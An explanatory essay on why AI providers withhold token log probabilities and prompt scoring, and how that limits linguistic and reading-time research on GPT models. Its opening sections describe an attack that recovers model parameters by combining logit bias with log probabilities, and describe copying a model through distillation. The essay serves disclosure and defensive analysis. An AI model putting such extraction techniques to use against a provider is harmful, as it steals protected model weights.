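OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Their paper suggests several defences, such as adding noise to the logits or refusing requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI seems to have chosen something close to the second defence. According to a developer in the forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, logit bias no longer affects the log probabilities that the API returns.

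This narrow fix left top-k lists in place. Removing log probabilities altogether would have been a worse defence than removing logit bias. Both papers describe ways to recover logits from the model's choice of tokens alone, though these take more queries and require logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that worked without logit bias. So the leak can explain why OpenAI separated logit bias from log probabilities, but it doesn't explain well why some models return no log probabilities at all.

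Carlini and colleagues note that prompt scoring, which combined echo with log probabilities, would have made their attack cheaper, because a single request would have returned a list of log probabilities for every position in a long text. They also compare OpenAI's removal of this combination in 2023 to the defence they propose. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, so the comparison may be a hint that the removal was a security measure, but it is not a statement by the company.

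### Copying a model by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A student can learn from the teacher's text alone, but it learns faster from the teacher's probabilities. The difference shows in what each method minimises during training. When the student has only the text, its loss at each position is

−log q(t)

where t is the token the teacher wrote and q(t) is the probability the student gave it. When the student also has the teacher's probabilities p, the loss is

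−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

summed over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" at 0.60, "were" at 0.25 and "have" at 0.10. A text contains only one of these continuations. If it happens to be "are", the first loss pushes the student towards giving "are" all the probability, and the student needs many more examples to discover that "were" is also common. The second loss includes this information from the start. Averaged over enough of the teacher's text, the two losses are equal, so probabilities mainly save the copier examples and money.

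For this purpose, a short list is almost as good as the full distribution. In a test a developer describes in the same forum thread, the two most probable tokens together had 99.7% of the probability, so a list of 20 would have left out almost nothing that a student model needs to learn.

Prompt scoring would have been even more useful for copying a model. A competitor could have submitted existing documents and received the teacher model's top five predictions at every position, without paying for any generated text. If OpenAI was worried about distillation in 2023, removing prompt scoring made sense.

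However, the evidence that OpenAI was worried is weak. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that most providers withhold full distributions because they are large and expensive to send, "but perhaps also" to prevent abuse such as distillation. Size alone may explain the decision. With 100,000 vocabulary entries at four bytes each, a full distribution takes up 400 kilobytes, so a 500-token answer would require 200 megabytes. But size cannot explain why OpenAI ended prompt scoring, which requires only one number per token.

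OpenAI came closest to addressing the subject when it cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning. This can naturally be read as a concern about distillation, because a competitor could train a student model on that reasoning, but the statement is about text and does not mention log probabilities. On the forum, a user wrote that OpenAI wants to stop its models from being "stolen", but explicitly presented this as their own understanding.

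OpenAI's handling of its chat models also counts against this motive. It lengthened the top-k list from 5 tokens to 20 and kept offering the longer list with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it would hardly have done if it thought the lists helped competitors much. Even without the lists, a student model can be trained on the generated text, which OpenAI has to provide because that is its product.

### Hidden reasoning and product design

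When a model reasons before it answers, the log probability of an answer token no longer measures how likely the model is to reach that answer, which is what most developers want to know. For example, a model might answer the same multiple-choice question 100 times, with its reasoning arriving at B in 60 runs and C in 40. By the end of each run, the model has already written down its conclusion, so it gives the matching letter a probability of 0.99. In the runs that end in B, the API would report 99% confidence in B, although the model reaches B only 60% of the time. A developer who used this number to decide which answers to trust would be badly misled.

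This is a good reason to be careful with the number, but not a conclusive reason to withhold it. The same thing happens when a user asks GPT-4o to think step by step before answering, and the API returns log probabilities in that case. But GPT-4o's user can read the reasoning and see what the probability depends on.

OpenAI's other restrictions fit this explanation. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability settings when GPT-6 models reason. All of these settings let a user control or inspect how the model picks its tokens, and OpenAI appears to treat them as a group, available only when the model answers without reasoning. A security motive could also explain this grouping, since Carlini and colleagues warned that temperature and similar settings might also leak logits over a series of requests.

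OpenAI may also restrict token probabilities because they are hard to maintain. Chat models use hidden special tokens, for example to start a function call (a request to run an outside program). According to a developer in the thread on specific tokens, the API leaves these out and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If a function call had a probability of 0.30, a word with a true probability of 0.42 would be listed at 0.60. This rescaling would preserve the ratios between ordinary words' probabilities but change their absolute values. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer guesses that OpenAI dropped log probabilities for gpt-5-chat because they required a separate calculation of this kind. The account of the rescaling comes from users' experiments, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

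Prompt scoring also requires extra computation. To continue a text, a model needs logits only at the last position of the prompt, but scoring the prompt requires them at every position. OpenAI also caches prompts and charges customers less for an opening they have recently sent. According to its changelog, the longer-lasting version of this cache stores key and value tensors, the intermediate results that later tokens need from earlier ones in the attention blocks. This lets the server skip most of the computation for the repeated text, including the final hidden states needed to score it. To offer prompt scoring, OpenAI would have to redo that computation or store the scores too. This could help explain why the feature has not come back, but OpenAI has never given it as a reason, and the company could presumably make an exception for customers willing to pay the full price.

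Google has moved in the same direction. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. This does little to show which explanation accounts for OpenAI's restrictions, because Google received the same warning about parameter leakage, has the same competitors to worry about, and also sells models that reason before they answer.

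### How the reasons fit the timing

The two papers on parameter leakage came out in March 2024, a year after the first chat models and five months after OpenAI blocked prompt scoring in October 2023, so neither restriction was a response to their publication. OpenAI learned about the attack before publication, since it gave the researchers permission to test its models, but there is no evidence that it knew as early as October. It could also have acted on a general concern, because researchers had been writing about distillation since 2015 and about stealing models through APIs since 2016.

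OpenAI probably did not remove prompt scoring in October to protect its parameters, because two months later it opened the same leak on its best model. In December 2023, it added log probabilities to the chat interface, where users could also apply logit bias. Carlini and colleagues later used this combination against gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, and they list GPT-4 among the models it exposed.

Concern about distillation explains the October restriction somewhat better, because prompt scoring gives a copier more information for less money than probability lists for generated tokens do. OpenAI also left prompt scoring on babbage-002 and davinci-002, two base models that few competitors would have wanted to copy. OpenAI may instead have wanted to make it harder for an author or publisher to argue that a particular book was in the training data. That motive would apply more specifically to prompt scoring,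 which shows how predictable a supplied text is to the model and could therefore help support such an argument. OpenAI has said nothing to support either explanation.

OpenAI's later decisions point more clearly to product design as the reason. It withheld log probabilities from o1 while still offering them on GPT-4o, and later restored them on GPT-5.1, then its flagship, but only for answers given without reasoning. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to protect its parameters or hinder copying, it would have had little reason to restore access on its newest model. It also restored access only where log probabilities are meaningful. GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation because it cannot answer without reasoning and so never meets the condition. The one exception is gpt-5-chat, which did not reason but reportedly returned no log probabilities either.

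Hidden reasoning cannot explain why prompt scoring is still unavailable. With reasoning effort set to "none", no hidden text separates the researcher's sentence from the model's predictions, so the score of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" would be as well defined on GPT-5.1 as on GPT-3.

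## What probing studies can no longer measure

Researchers can no longer get the probability of a sentence they supply from any GPT model that OpenAI publicly hosts. This rules out most grammar tests and the standard kind of reading-time study. Studies that need only one answer token's probability still work on a few models. The table compares what is possible on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI plans to retire in January 2027, and on its newest models.

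| Research design | Least access it needs | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs scored as whole sentences | Prompt scoring | No | No |
| Reading times predicted from surprisal | Prompt scoring | No | No |
| Reading times predicted from entropy | Full distribution at every position | No | No |
| Ratings read from a surprisal curve | Log probabilities of a few possible answer tokens | Usually | No |
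| Trained probes, brain encoding | Hidden states | No | No |
| Activation patching | Hidden states that the researcher can change | No | No |

### Grammatical minimal pairs

The BLiMP benchmark (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 for each of 67 grammatical contrasts. A script generated the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. One pair consists of "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", which is ungrammatical because "boast" cannot take a person as its object. Crowd workers then judged a sample of the pairs. Individual workers chose the sentence meant to be grammatical 88.6% of the time, and the majority vote of 20 workers matched it 96.4% of the time.

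GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 81.5% of pairs, but its accuracy varied with the rule being tested. It scored 99.6% on matching a reflexive pronoun to its antecedent ("Many girls insulted themselves"), slightly better than individual people. On island effects, which are limits on how questions can be formed, it scored 70.6%, compared with 84.9% for people. CoLA, an older benchmark, could also test grammar, but it required a classifier trained on labelled sentences. Warstadt and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to separate what the model had already learned from what the classifier learned from the labels.

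*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. The benchmark's creators had already acknowledged that it contains sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. This supports the comparison within a pair, but a model still might not do as well on the more varied sentences people write.

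It would be hard to guess how a current GPT model such as GPT-6 would do on BLiMP, because the models that researchers can measure show no clear upward trend. The six open-weight base models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 75% and 80% using the average log probability per token. This is no better than GPT-2 in 2019, although the two studies scored sentences slightly differently. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than Llama-3.2-1B, which has about an eighth of the parameters.

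SyntaxGym, another collection of tests, presents several versions of each sentence, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know" in place of "knows". Its original tests compare surprisal at the critical word. Looking up both verb forms in a top-k list may work for this example, but not for the many BLiMP pairs that differ in word order or in a rare word.

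When a benchmark includes a closed GPT model, researchers have to measure that model differently. In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) tested whether models understand what a construction implies. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. For the open models, they compared the length-corrected log probabilities of the plausible and implausible versions. They could not get probabilities from GPT-5, so they estimated its preferences through prompting.

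GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions accurately, while open models with 70 billion parameters failed on some. Part of that gap may come from the change of method, and prompt scoring would have settled whether it does. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because a closely related model, a GPT-5 chat model, wrote the example sentences. Human checks found the items generally sound, with a majority vote matching the intended answer 96.65% of the time, but these checks cannot measure how much either factor helped GPT-5.

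New benchmarks still rely on probabilities. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a collection of Romanian minimal pairs from November, uses a score called SLOR:

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log P_u(s)) / n

Here P(s) is the model's probability for the sentence, P_u(s) is the product of the overall frequencies of its tokens, and n is the number of tokens. The subtraction keeps a sentence from scoring lower merely because it contains rare words. The only OpenAI model that *BLiMP-RO* scores this way is GPT-2, which was seven years old by then.

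### Reading times

Reading-time studies need the surprisal of every word in texts that people have already read in a laboratory. They often use two English collections. For the Dundee Corpus, researchers tracked the eyes of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. For the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read stories by pressing a key to see each word. The model does not generate these texts, so log probabilities for generated tokens cannot provide the surprisals these studies need.

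The usual analysis fits two regressions to the reading times. The first includes word properties such as length and frequency, and the second adds the language model's surprisal. The improvement in log-likelihood measures how much surprisal helps predict reading times.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, ran this analysis with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families. In each family, every step up in size made the fit to reading times worse. They found that larger models assigned too high a probability to nouns, adjectives and names, probably because the models were trained on far more text about the subject than any human reader has seen. The regressions therefore underestimated how long people spend on those words.

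The amount of training also affects how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reports that for most models of contemporary size, the fit peaks after about two billion training tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models are trained on, and then declines. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) is consistent with this, since n-gram models predict each word from only the last few words.

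The pattern may not hold in every language. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tested models of 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters on Chinese reading data. The larger models often fit the data better, but for total reading time on one corpus, the fit peaked at 160 million parameters.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, also makes its expectations more like a human reader's. The study compared 26 models, including babbage-002, davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on the same two English corpora. It excluded GPT-4 because the model's probabilities were unavailable in October 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct because OpenAI had just restricted the combination of settings the study needed.

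The table shows how much surprisal from some of these models improved the predictions. Higher is better.

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, tuned | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
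| davinci-002 (base), text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |

The smallest GPT-2 beat all of them, with 15.23 on Dundee and 15.61 on Natural Stories.

Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that tuned models are often worse at simulating human reading, but for LLaMA-2 and Falcon, the tuned version did better in 8 of the 10 comparisons. The case against tuning depends largely on a second measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Among base models, higher perplexity went with a better fit to reading times. Tuning usually raised perplexity, so by that trend the tuned models' fit should have improved more than it did. In 32 of 34 combinations of tuned model, corpus and measure, they fell below the trend line for base models.

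Putting an instruction before the text, such as a request to complete the sentence as simply as possible, sometimes helped, but 448 of 468 results still fell below the line. Asking models directly which words are hard to read gave answers whose correlations with reading times were near zero.

Even the four closed models in the study gave incomplete data. The best predictor was Rényi entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next word:

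H = 2 · log₂ Σ √pᵢ

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the square root gives improbable words a lot of weight. Suppose 1,000 words have a probability of 0.00001 each. Together they hold only 1% of the probability but add 3.16 to the sum. A single word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.71. A list of the top 5 or 20 tokens leaves out most of what the improbable words add. Kuribayashi and colleagues could therefore calculate only surprisal for the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and researchers with only prompt scoring would face the same limit today.

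Nobody can run this analysis on GPT-6. This matters little to a psychologist who only needs a good predictor of English reading times, because the smallest GPT-2 is free and probably predicts them better. But researchers who want to know why larger models do worse can't study the most interesting cases.

Final probabilities may also give a misleading answer to that question. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the intermediate layers of 21 open-weight models. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the hidden state at each layer and skips the remaining layers. For key-press reading times on Natural Stories, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit by 23.6 on average, and surprisal from the last fifth improved it by 7.1. For a slower task, in which people choose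 between two possible next words, the last fifth did better, with an improvement of 31.8 compared with 1.6 for the first fifth.

When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally predicted human data as well as smaller ones or better. The earlier result had depended on looking only at the last layer. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that the analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a good fit by luck. However, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that typically around 80% of internal layers beat the best last-layer result in the same model family, though the share was much lower for some models. If OpenAI restored prompt scoring, researchers would still see only the last layer, where large models match human data least well.

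Some studies need to change the model as well. Garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead readers to misinterpret them at first, and language models' surprisal usually underestimates how much these sentences slow people down. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned models on human reading times so that their surprisal would account for the slowdown, then checked whether they still predicted ordinary reading and passed BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. Log probabilities from an API would not be enough for this kind of training.

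### Ratings from surprisal curves

A newer method extends minimal pairs to judgments of degree and needs much less from the API. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, writes a prompt that asks for a rating, ends it just before the answer, and reads the surprisal of each possible number. The number with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the shape of the surprisal curve across all the numbers shows how strongly the model favours it.

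If a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.15, its rating is 4, the most likely answer. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not ratings, so the researcher divides each probability by 0.80 to make the five add up to 1. The entropy of the result is 1.73 bits, compared with 2.32 bits for five equally likely ratings. The probability is therefore spread fairly widely across the ratings, which the generated answer "4" alone would not show.

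Katz tried the method on four Qwen2.5 models in four kinds of task. One task used 30 pairs of passages that share key phrases but differ in whether they use them figuratively. In one pair, either words or a banner "hung in the air". A model succeeded if it rated the figurative passage as more metaphorical. These are the results for the two 14-billion-parameter models:

| Task | Base model | Tuned model |
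|---|---|---|
| Figurative or literal, 5-point scale | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| Figurative or literal, 9-point scale | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Causal statement or not, two answers | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| Causal statement or not, rating scales | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Whether a code fits a survey response | 67.5% | 75.0% |

Katz takes the first row as a sign that tuning may distort a model's probabilities. But the base model's lead nearly disappears when the scale has nine points instead of five, and the tuned model is ahead in the last three rows. The tests are small (30 pairs, 100 statements, and 40 combinations of text and code), so they can show that the method works but not much about tuning in general.

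Because the answer is a single generated token, researchers can use this method on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 whenever all the ratings appear among the top 20 tokens. A missing rating is often a minor problem. If its probability is below 0.001, leaving it out barely changes the entropy, although the curve has a gap at that point.

The same trick is a poor substitute when a study needs prompt scoring. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measured how far an AI agent's choice of action depends on parts of its input that should not affect it. On open-weight models, the full audit used the log probability of the supplied action text. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the study could only compare the log probabilities of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. For GPT-4o, removing the parts that should not matter shifted this comparison by 1.45 in one group of cases and 1.41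 in another, although the groups were chosen because they differed strongly in the full audit. Without prompt scoring, there is no way to tell whether GPT-4o behaves differently from the open-weight models or the substitute is too crude to detect the difference.

### Methods that need hidden states

The grammaticality probe of Wang and colleagues, trained to separate intact sentences from damaged ones, provides the clearest evidence on what hidden states offer beyond probabilities. The table compares the probe with log probabilities on three benchmarks that were not in its training data. Except in the first row, the figures are the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Each range covers the confidence intervals of all six models.

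| Test | Log probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, correct within pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, unpaired sentences | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired sentences | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's advantage was largest on unpaired sentences, where probability depends on both grammar and how likely anyone is to say the sentence. On SyntaxGym, the accuracy of log probabilities was close to chance. A probe trained only on English also generally beat log probabilities on tests in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese.

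The researchers then gave the probe the sentence's log probability as an extra input, which did not consistently improve its performance. A linear model that predicted log probabilities from the hidden states explained between 51% and 73% of their variation, so the hidden states already contained much of the information in the log probabilities. The probes usually worked best on hidden states from the middle layers, such as layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and output probabilities do not reveal those states. Restoring log probabilities to the GPT API would therefore recover only part of what researchers are missing.

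Probabilities are still useful. They were much better than the probe at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" from "The actor won the battle". Even within BLiMP, they did better than the probe on reflexive pronouns and ellipsis in all six models.

A trained probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but the model might never use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. A researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves one layer's hidden state at "keys". The researcher then runs "The key to the cabinet", replaces that layer's hidden state at "key" with the saved one, and checks whether "are" becomes more probable. If it does, the saved state helps to determine the verb. This test requires the ability to read and change hidden states, as well as access to next-token probabilities.

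Brain-encoding studies also use hidden states. Researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, then fit a regression that predicts the activity from the model's hidden states for the same text. Kuribayashi and colleagues report that in earlier studies, larger models predicted brain data better but reading times worse. They suspect this is because brain studies often looked at intermediate layers while reading studies used only the last. Researchers could not test this on a GPT model using text embeddings, because those come from a separate model.

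### Results that nobody can rerun

Researchers can still download and retest the 22 open-weight models from the 2023 reading-time study, but not the other four, which OpenAI has retired. Kuribayashi and colleagues noted that the GPT-3.5 models had become inaccessible before they finished the paper, and they recommended open models for this kind of work.

Losing access to a model's token probabilities prevents later researchers from fixing mistakes as well as checking results. The study added up the surprisals of a word's tokens, which was the usual method before Pimentel and Meister showed in 2024 that it gives slightly wrong values. Anyone can apply their correction to the GPT-2 results, but correcting the davinci-002 results would require probabilities that the API never returned and that nobody can now request. If the researchers saved each token's log probability, others could still try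 new regressions on the same texts, but they could not add a text or a language.

Other studies remain partly repeatable. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) compared how people and language models work out a hidden rule from examples. In one experiment, GPT-4 put its guesses into words, but OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown in October 2026. The experiments that compared a fine-tuned model's answer probabilities with human responses used an open-weight model, so other researchers can still repeat them.

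### Whether tuned models' probabilities are worth having

Every current GPT model is tuned, and some researchers avoid tuned models even when they can get the probabilities. Wang and colleagues excluded them because tuning changes the next-token distribution in ways that would have confounded their analysis. If most researchers share this view, the probabilities OpenAI withholds may have little scientific use.

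The evidence supports only a weak version of this objection. Surprisal from every tuned model in the 2023 reading-time study still significantly improved predictions of reading times, and Katz's tuned model matched or beat its base version on most tasks. Kauf and colleagues reported in 2024 that log probabilities reliably indicate semantic plausibility in both base and tuned models. Tuning can even help, since Aw and colleagues found that it brought models closer to human brain activity, the opposite of what the reading-time study suggested.

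A linguist studying what can be learned from ordinary text should prefer a base model, but OpenAI offers no replacement for davinci-002, the last large base model on its public API. A researcher who wants to know how a tuned GPT model handles negation or weighs two answers needs that model's own probabilities, however much tuning has changed them. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that change, because doing so requires prompt scoring on both the tuned model and the base model it came from.

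## Asking the model in words instead of reading its probabilities

When an API doesn't return a sentence's probability, a researcher can still ask the model whether the sentence is grammatical, or which of two sentences is better. This is called metalinguistic prompting, and it can be used with every GPT model, including those that return only text. But the answers often disagree with the same model's probabilities. They tend to be less accurate than the probabilities in models below about 70 billion parameters, though they can be more accurate in larger ones. The most carefully controlled test found no sign that a model's answers are based on its own probabilities.

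### The same sentences, scored and asked about

Hu and Levy measured the same knowledge both ways in six models. For the pair "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", the measurements looked like this:

| Method | What the model receives | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Each sentence with nothing added | The log probabilities of the two sentences |
| Asking about one sentence | A sentence and the question whether it is "a good sentence of English" | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" |
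| Asking about both | Both sentences, numbered, and the question which is better | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |

Even asking the model in words relies on token probabilities here, though only those for a one-word answer. A researcher using GPT-6.2 has less information, because the API returns only the sampled answer, without its probabilities.

Three of the six models were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because the API returned no token probabilities for chat models at the time. Flan-T5 has a different architecture from GPT, so Hu and Levy approximated its sentence scores by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden words.

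They used four tasks:

| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items from March 2023 |
| Choose the more plausible last word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and the same sentence with "interview" |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 345 pairs from SyntaxGym and 390 from BLiMP |
| Choose the better of two sentences | The same 735 pairs |

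Hu and Levy included the news items because the models were very unlikely to have seen them in training. Each task had three kinds of prompt: a simple question, an instruction addressed to a "helpful writing assistant", and a more complex question that put the test sentence further from the point where the model answers. When the model had to choose between two options, Hu and Levy ran both orders and averaged the results, in case the model favoured the first option.

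The direct method nearly always did best, with a few exceptions in the two tasks about words. The smallest Flan-T5 model predicted last words best when given an instruction, and the two davinci models did relatively well at choosing between words when given the complex question. In every model that scored above chance, asking about both sentences together gave higher accuracy than asking about each one separately, so minimal pairs help even when the researcher has to ask in words.

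Hu and Levy also checked whether the two methods agreed item by item. For each pair, they calculated how much more probable the good sentence was than the bad one, and how strongly the model favoured the right answer when asked. If the model's answers directly reflected its probabilities, these two numbers would rise and fall together. The correlation was fairly strong for some combinations of task and prompt, but it weakened as the task became less like predicting a word and the prompt became less like plain text.

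Reading probabilities directly can also underestimate a model's ability. In a small follow-up in Mandarin, text-davinci-003 picked the better of two Chinese sentences about 80% of the time when asked, but its sentence probabilities favoured the better one only about 60% of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may score a lone Chinese sentence badly and benefit from the extra Chinese text in the question.

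### Why a wrong answer does not prove missing knowledge

To answer a question about grammar, a model must have learned the rule, understand what "grammatical" means, and report the result in the requested form. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included that word. It could have learned every rule of English and still be unable to answer.

Suppose a model's probabilities favour the grammatical sentence in 95% of pairs, but its answers match its probabilities only 70% of the time. It will then answer correctly in 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68% of cases. A researcher who sees only the answers would conclude that the model's grammar is poor, even though most of the errors come from answers that don't match its probabilities.

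Hu and Levy relate this to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired person may get the verb wrong in a long sentence and still know the rule. They propose treating a language model's sentence probabilities as competence and its answers to prompts as performance.

The linguist Roni Katzir, whom they quote, rejects any such distinction for language models. A person who makes an agreement error can often correct it with more time, which shows that they knew the rule. He argues that a model computes its next-word probabilities the same way every time, so "further time and resources are of no use" and its failures must be failures of competence.

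That claim was already doubtful in 2023. Hu and Levy point out that models sometimes correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they can write out their reasoning first, which reasoning models now do routinely. Katzir is right that a failure to answer is a real fact about the model and needs an explanation, but it may reflect how the model handles questions, and it doesn't settle whether the model's predictions follow the rule.

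### The dispute over GPT-3.5's grammar

A long argument about whether language models have learned English grammar depended largely on whether researchers asked the models in words or read their probabilities. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences covering eight grammatical phenomena, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times, which gave 800 answers per model.

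Average accuracy was 57.2%, barely above chance. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time, and text-davinci-003 answered yes 89.1% of the time. That model therefore got almost all the grammatical sentences right but only an estimated 8% to 19% of the ungrammatical ones. The researchers also tested 80 people on the same sentences. People did no better than the models on grammatical sentences but far better on ungrammatical ones.

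When asked about the same sentence again, the models also switched between yes and no roughly a fifth of the time, and repetition did not make them more accurate or more stable. Dentella and colleagues treat this as a sign that the models lack stable rules, since software doesn't get tired or distracted. A simpler explanation is that the study used the default settings, under which a GPT model picks its words partly at random. If a model answers yes with a fixed probability of 0.88, two answers in a row will differ 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, although nothing in the model has changed. Reading the probability of "yes" would have shown this directly.

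Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reused the same sentences in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities that the two davinci models gave to the sentences in each pair. The models scored at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The game that the child who the lawnmower had startled was playing". People scored below chance on those sentences too, at 47.1%.

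The probabilities also tracked finer differences in human judgment. The more surprising a sentence was compared with its counterpart, the fewer people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. Some of the sentences are debatable. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had classed as ungrammatical.

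The original study had told people, but not the models, to press C for correct or N for not correct. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues included a matching instruction in the prompt, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, so the original wording had caused at least part of the bias. With the new prompt, the two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

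Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this was a different test. More than half of the sentences were new, and only the models got a second sentence to compare. The three researchers then looked for the surprisal threshold that best separated the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones, and the results were close to those from the original questions:

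| Test | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question about one sentence | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Best surprisal threshold for one sentence | 60% | 58% |
| Probabilities of two matched sentences | At or near 100% for most phenomena | At or near 100% for most phenomena |

The three researchers also questioned how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had coded the answers. One model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which counted as correct because it ended in the right letter. This is a fair complaint about a few answers. They acknowledged that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the older models, but noted that the test sentences were already online by then, so the newer models might have been trained on them.

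The probability of a single sentence also depends on its length and content, so the threshold result is less damaging than it looks. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues later tried several corrections for length and word frequency on GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Even with the best correction, a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, while the same models ranked about 80% of matched pairs correctly. They admit this is puzzling, because one might expect models that almost always write grammatical sentences to separate them more cleanly from ungrammatical ones.

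*Language Models as Models of Language* concludes that the reply strongly qualifies the original negative results. That seems right for the claim that the models had not learned the rules, but the claim that they were worse than people at judging a single sentence holds for the two davinci models. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues argued that prompting underestimates a model's knowledge of grammar, but they used only prompting on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which had no prompt scoring. They could therefore measure how well GPT-4 answers but couldn't check whether its answers match its probabilities.

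### Judging whether a sentence is plausible

Grammar might be an unfair test, since few texts discuss whether a sentence is grammatical. Everyday plausibility is easier to ask about. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT), each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. A model should prefer "The teacher bought the laptop" to "The laptop bought the teacher", and "The nanny tutored the boy" to "The boy tutored the nanny".

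Log probabilities gave similar results in all six versions, with scores of 93% to 97% on the impossible events and 71% to 82% on the unlikely ones, where people scored 95%. Prompting worked only for Mistral. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts, although their probabilities showed that they had learned a good deal about which events are plausible.

Mistral's own results depended heavily on the wording. These are its scores on the sentences about unlikely events:

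| Method | Base | Tuned | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes or no, with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
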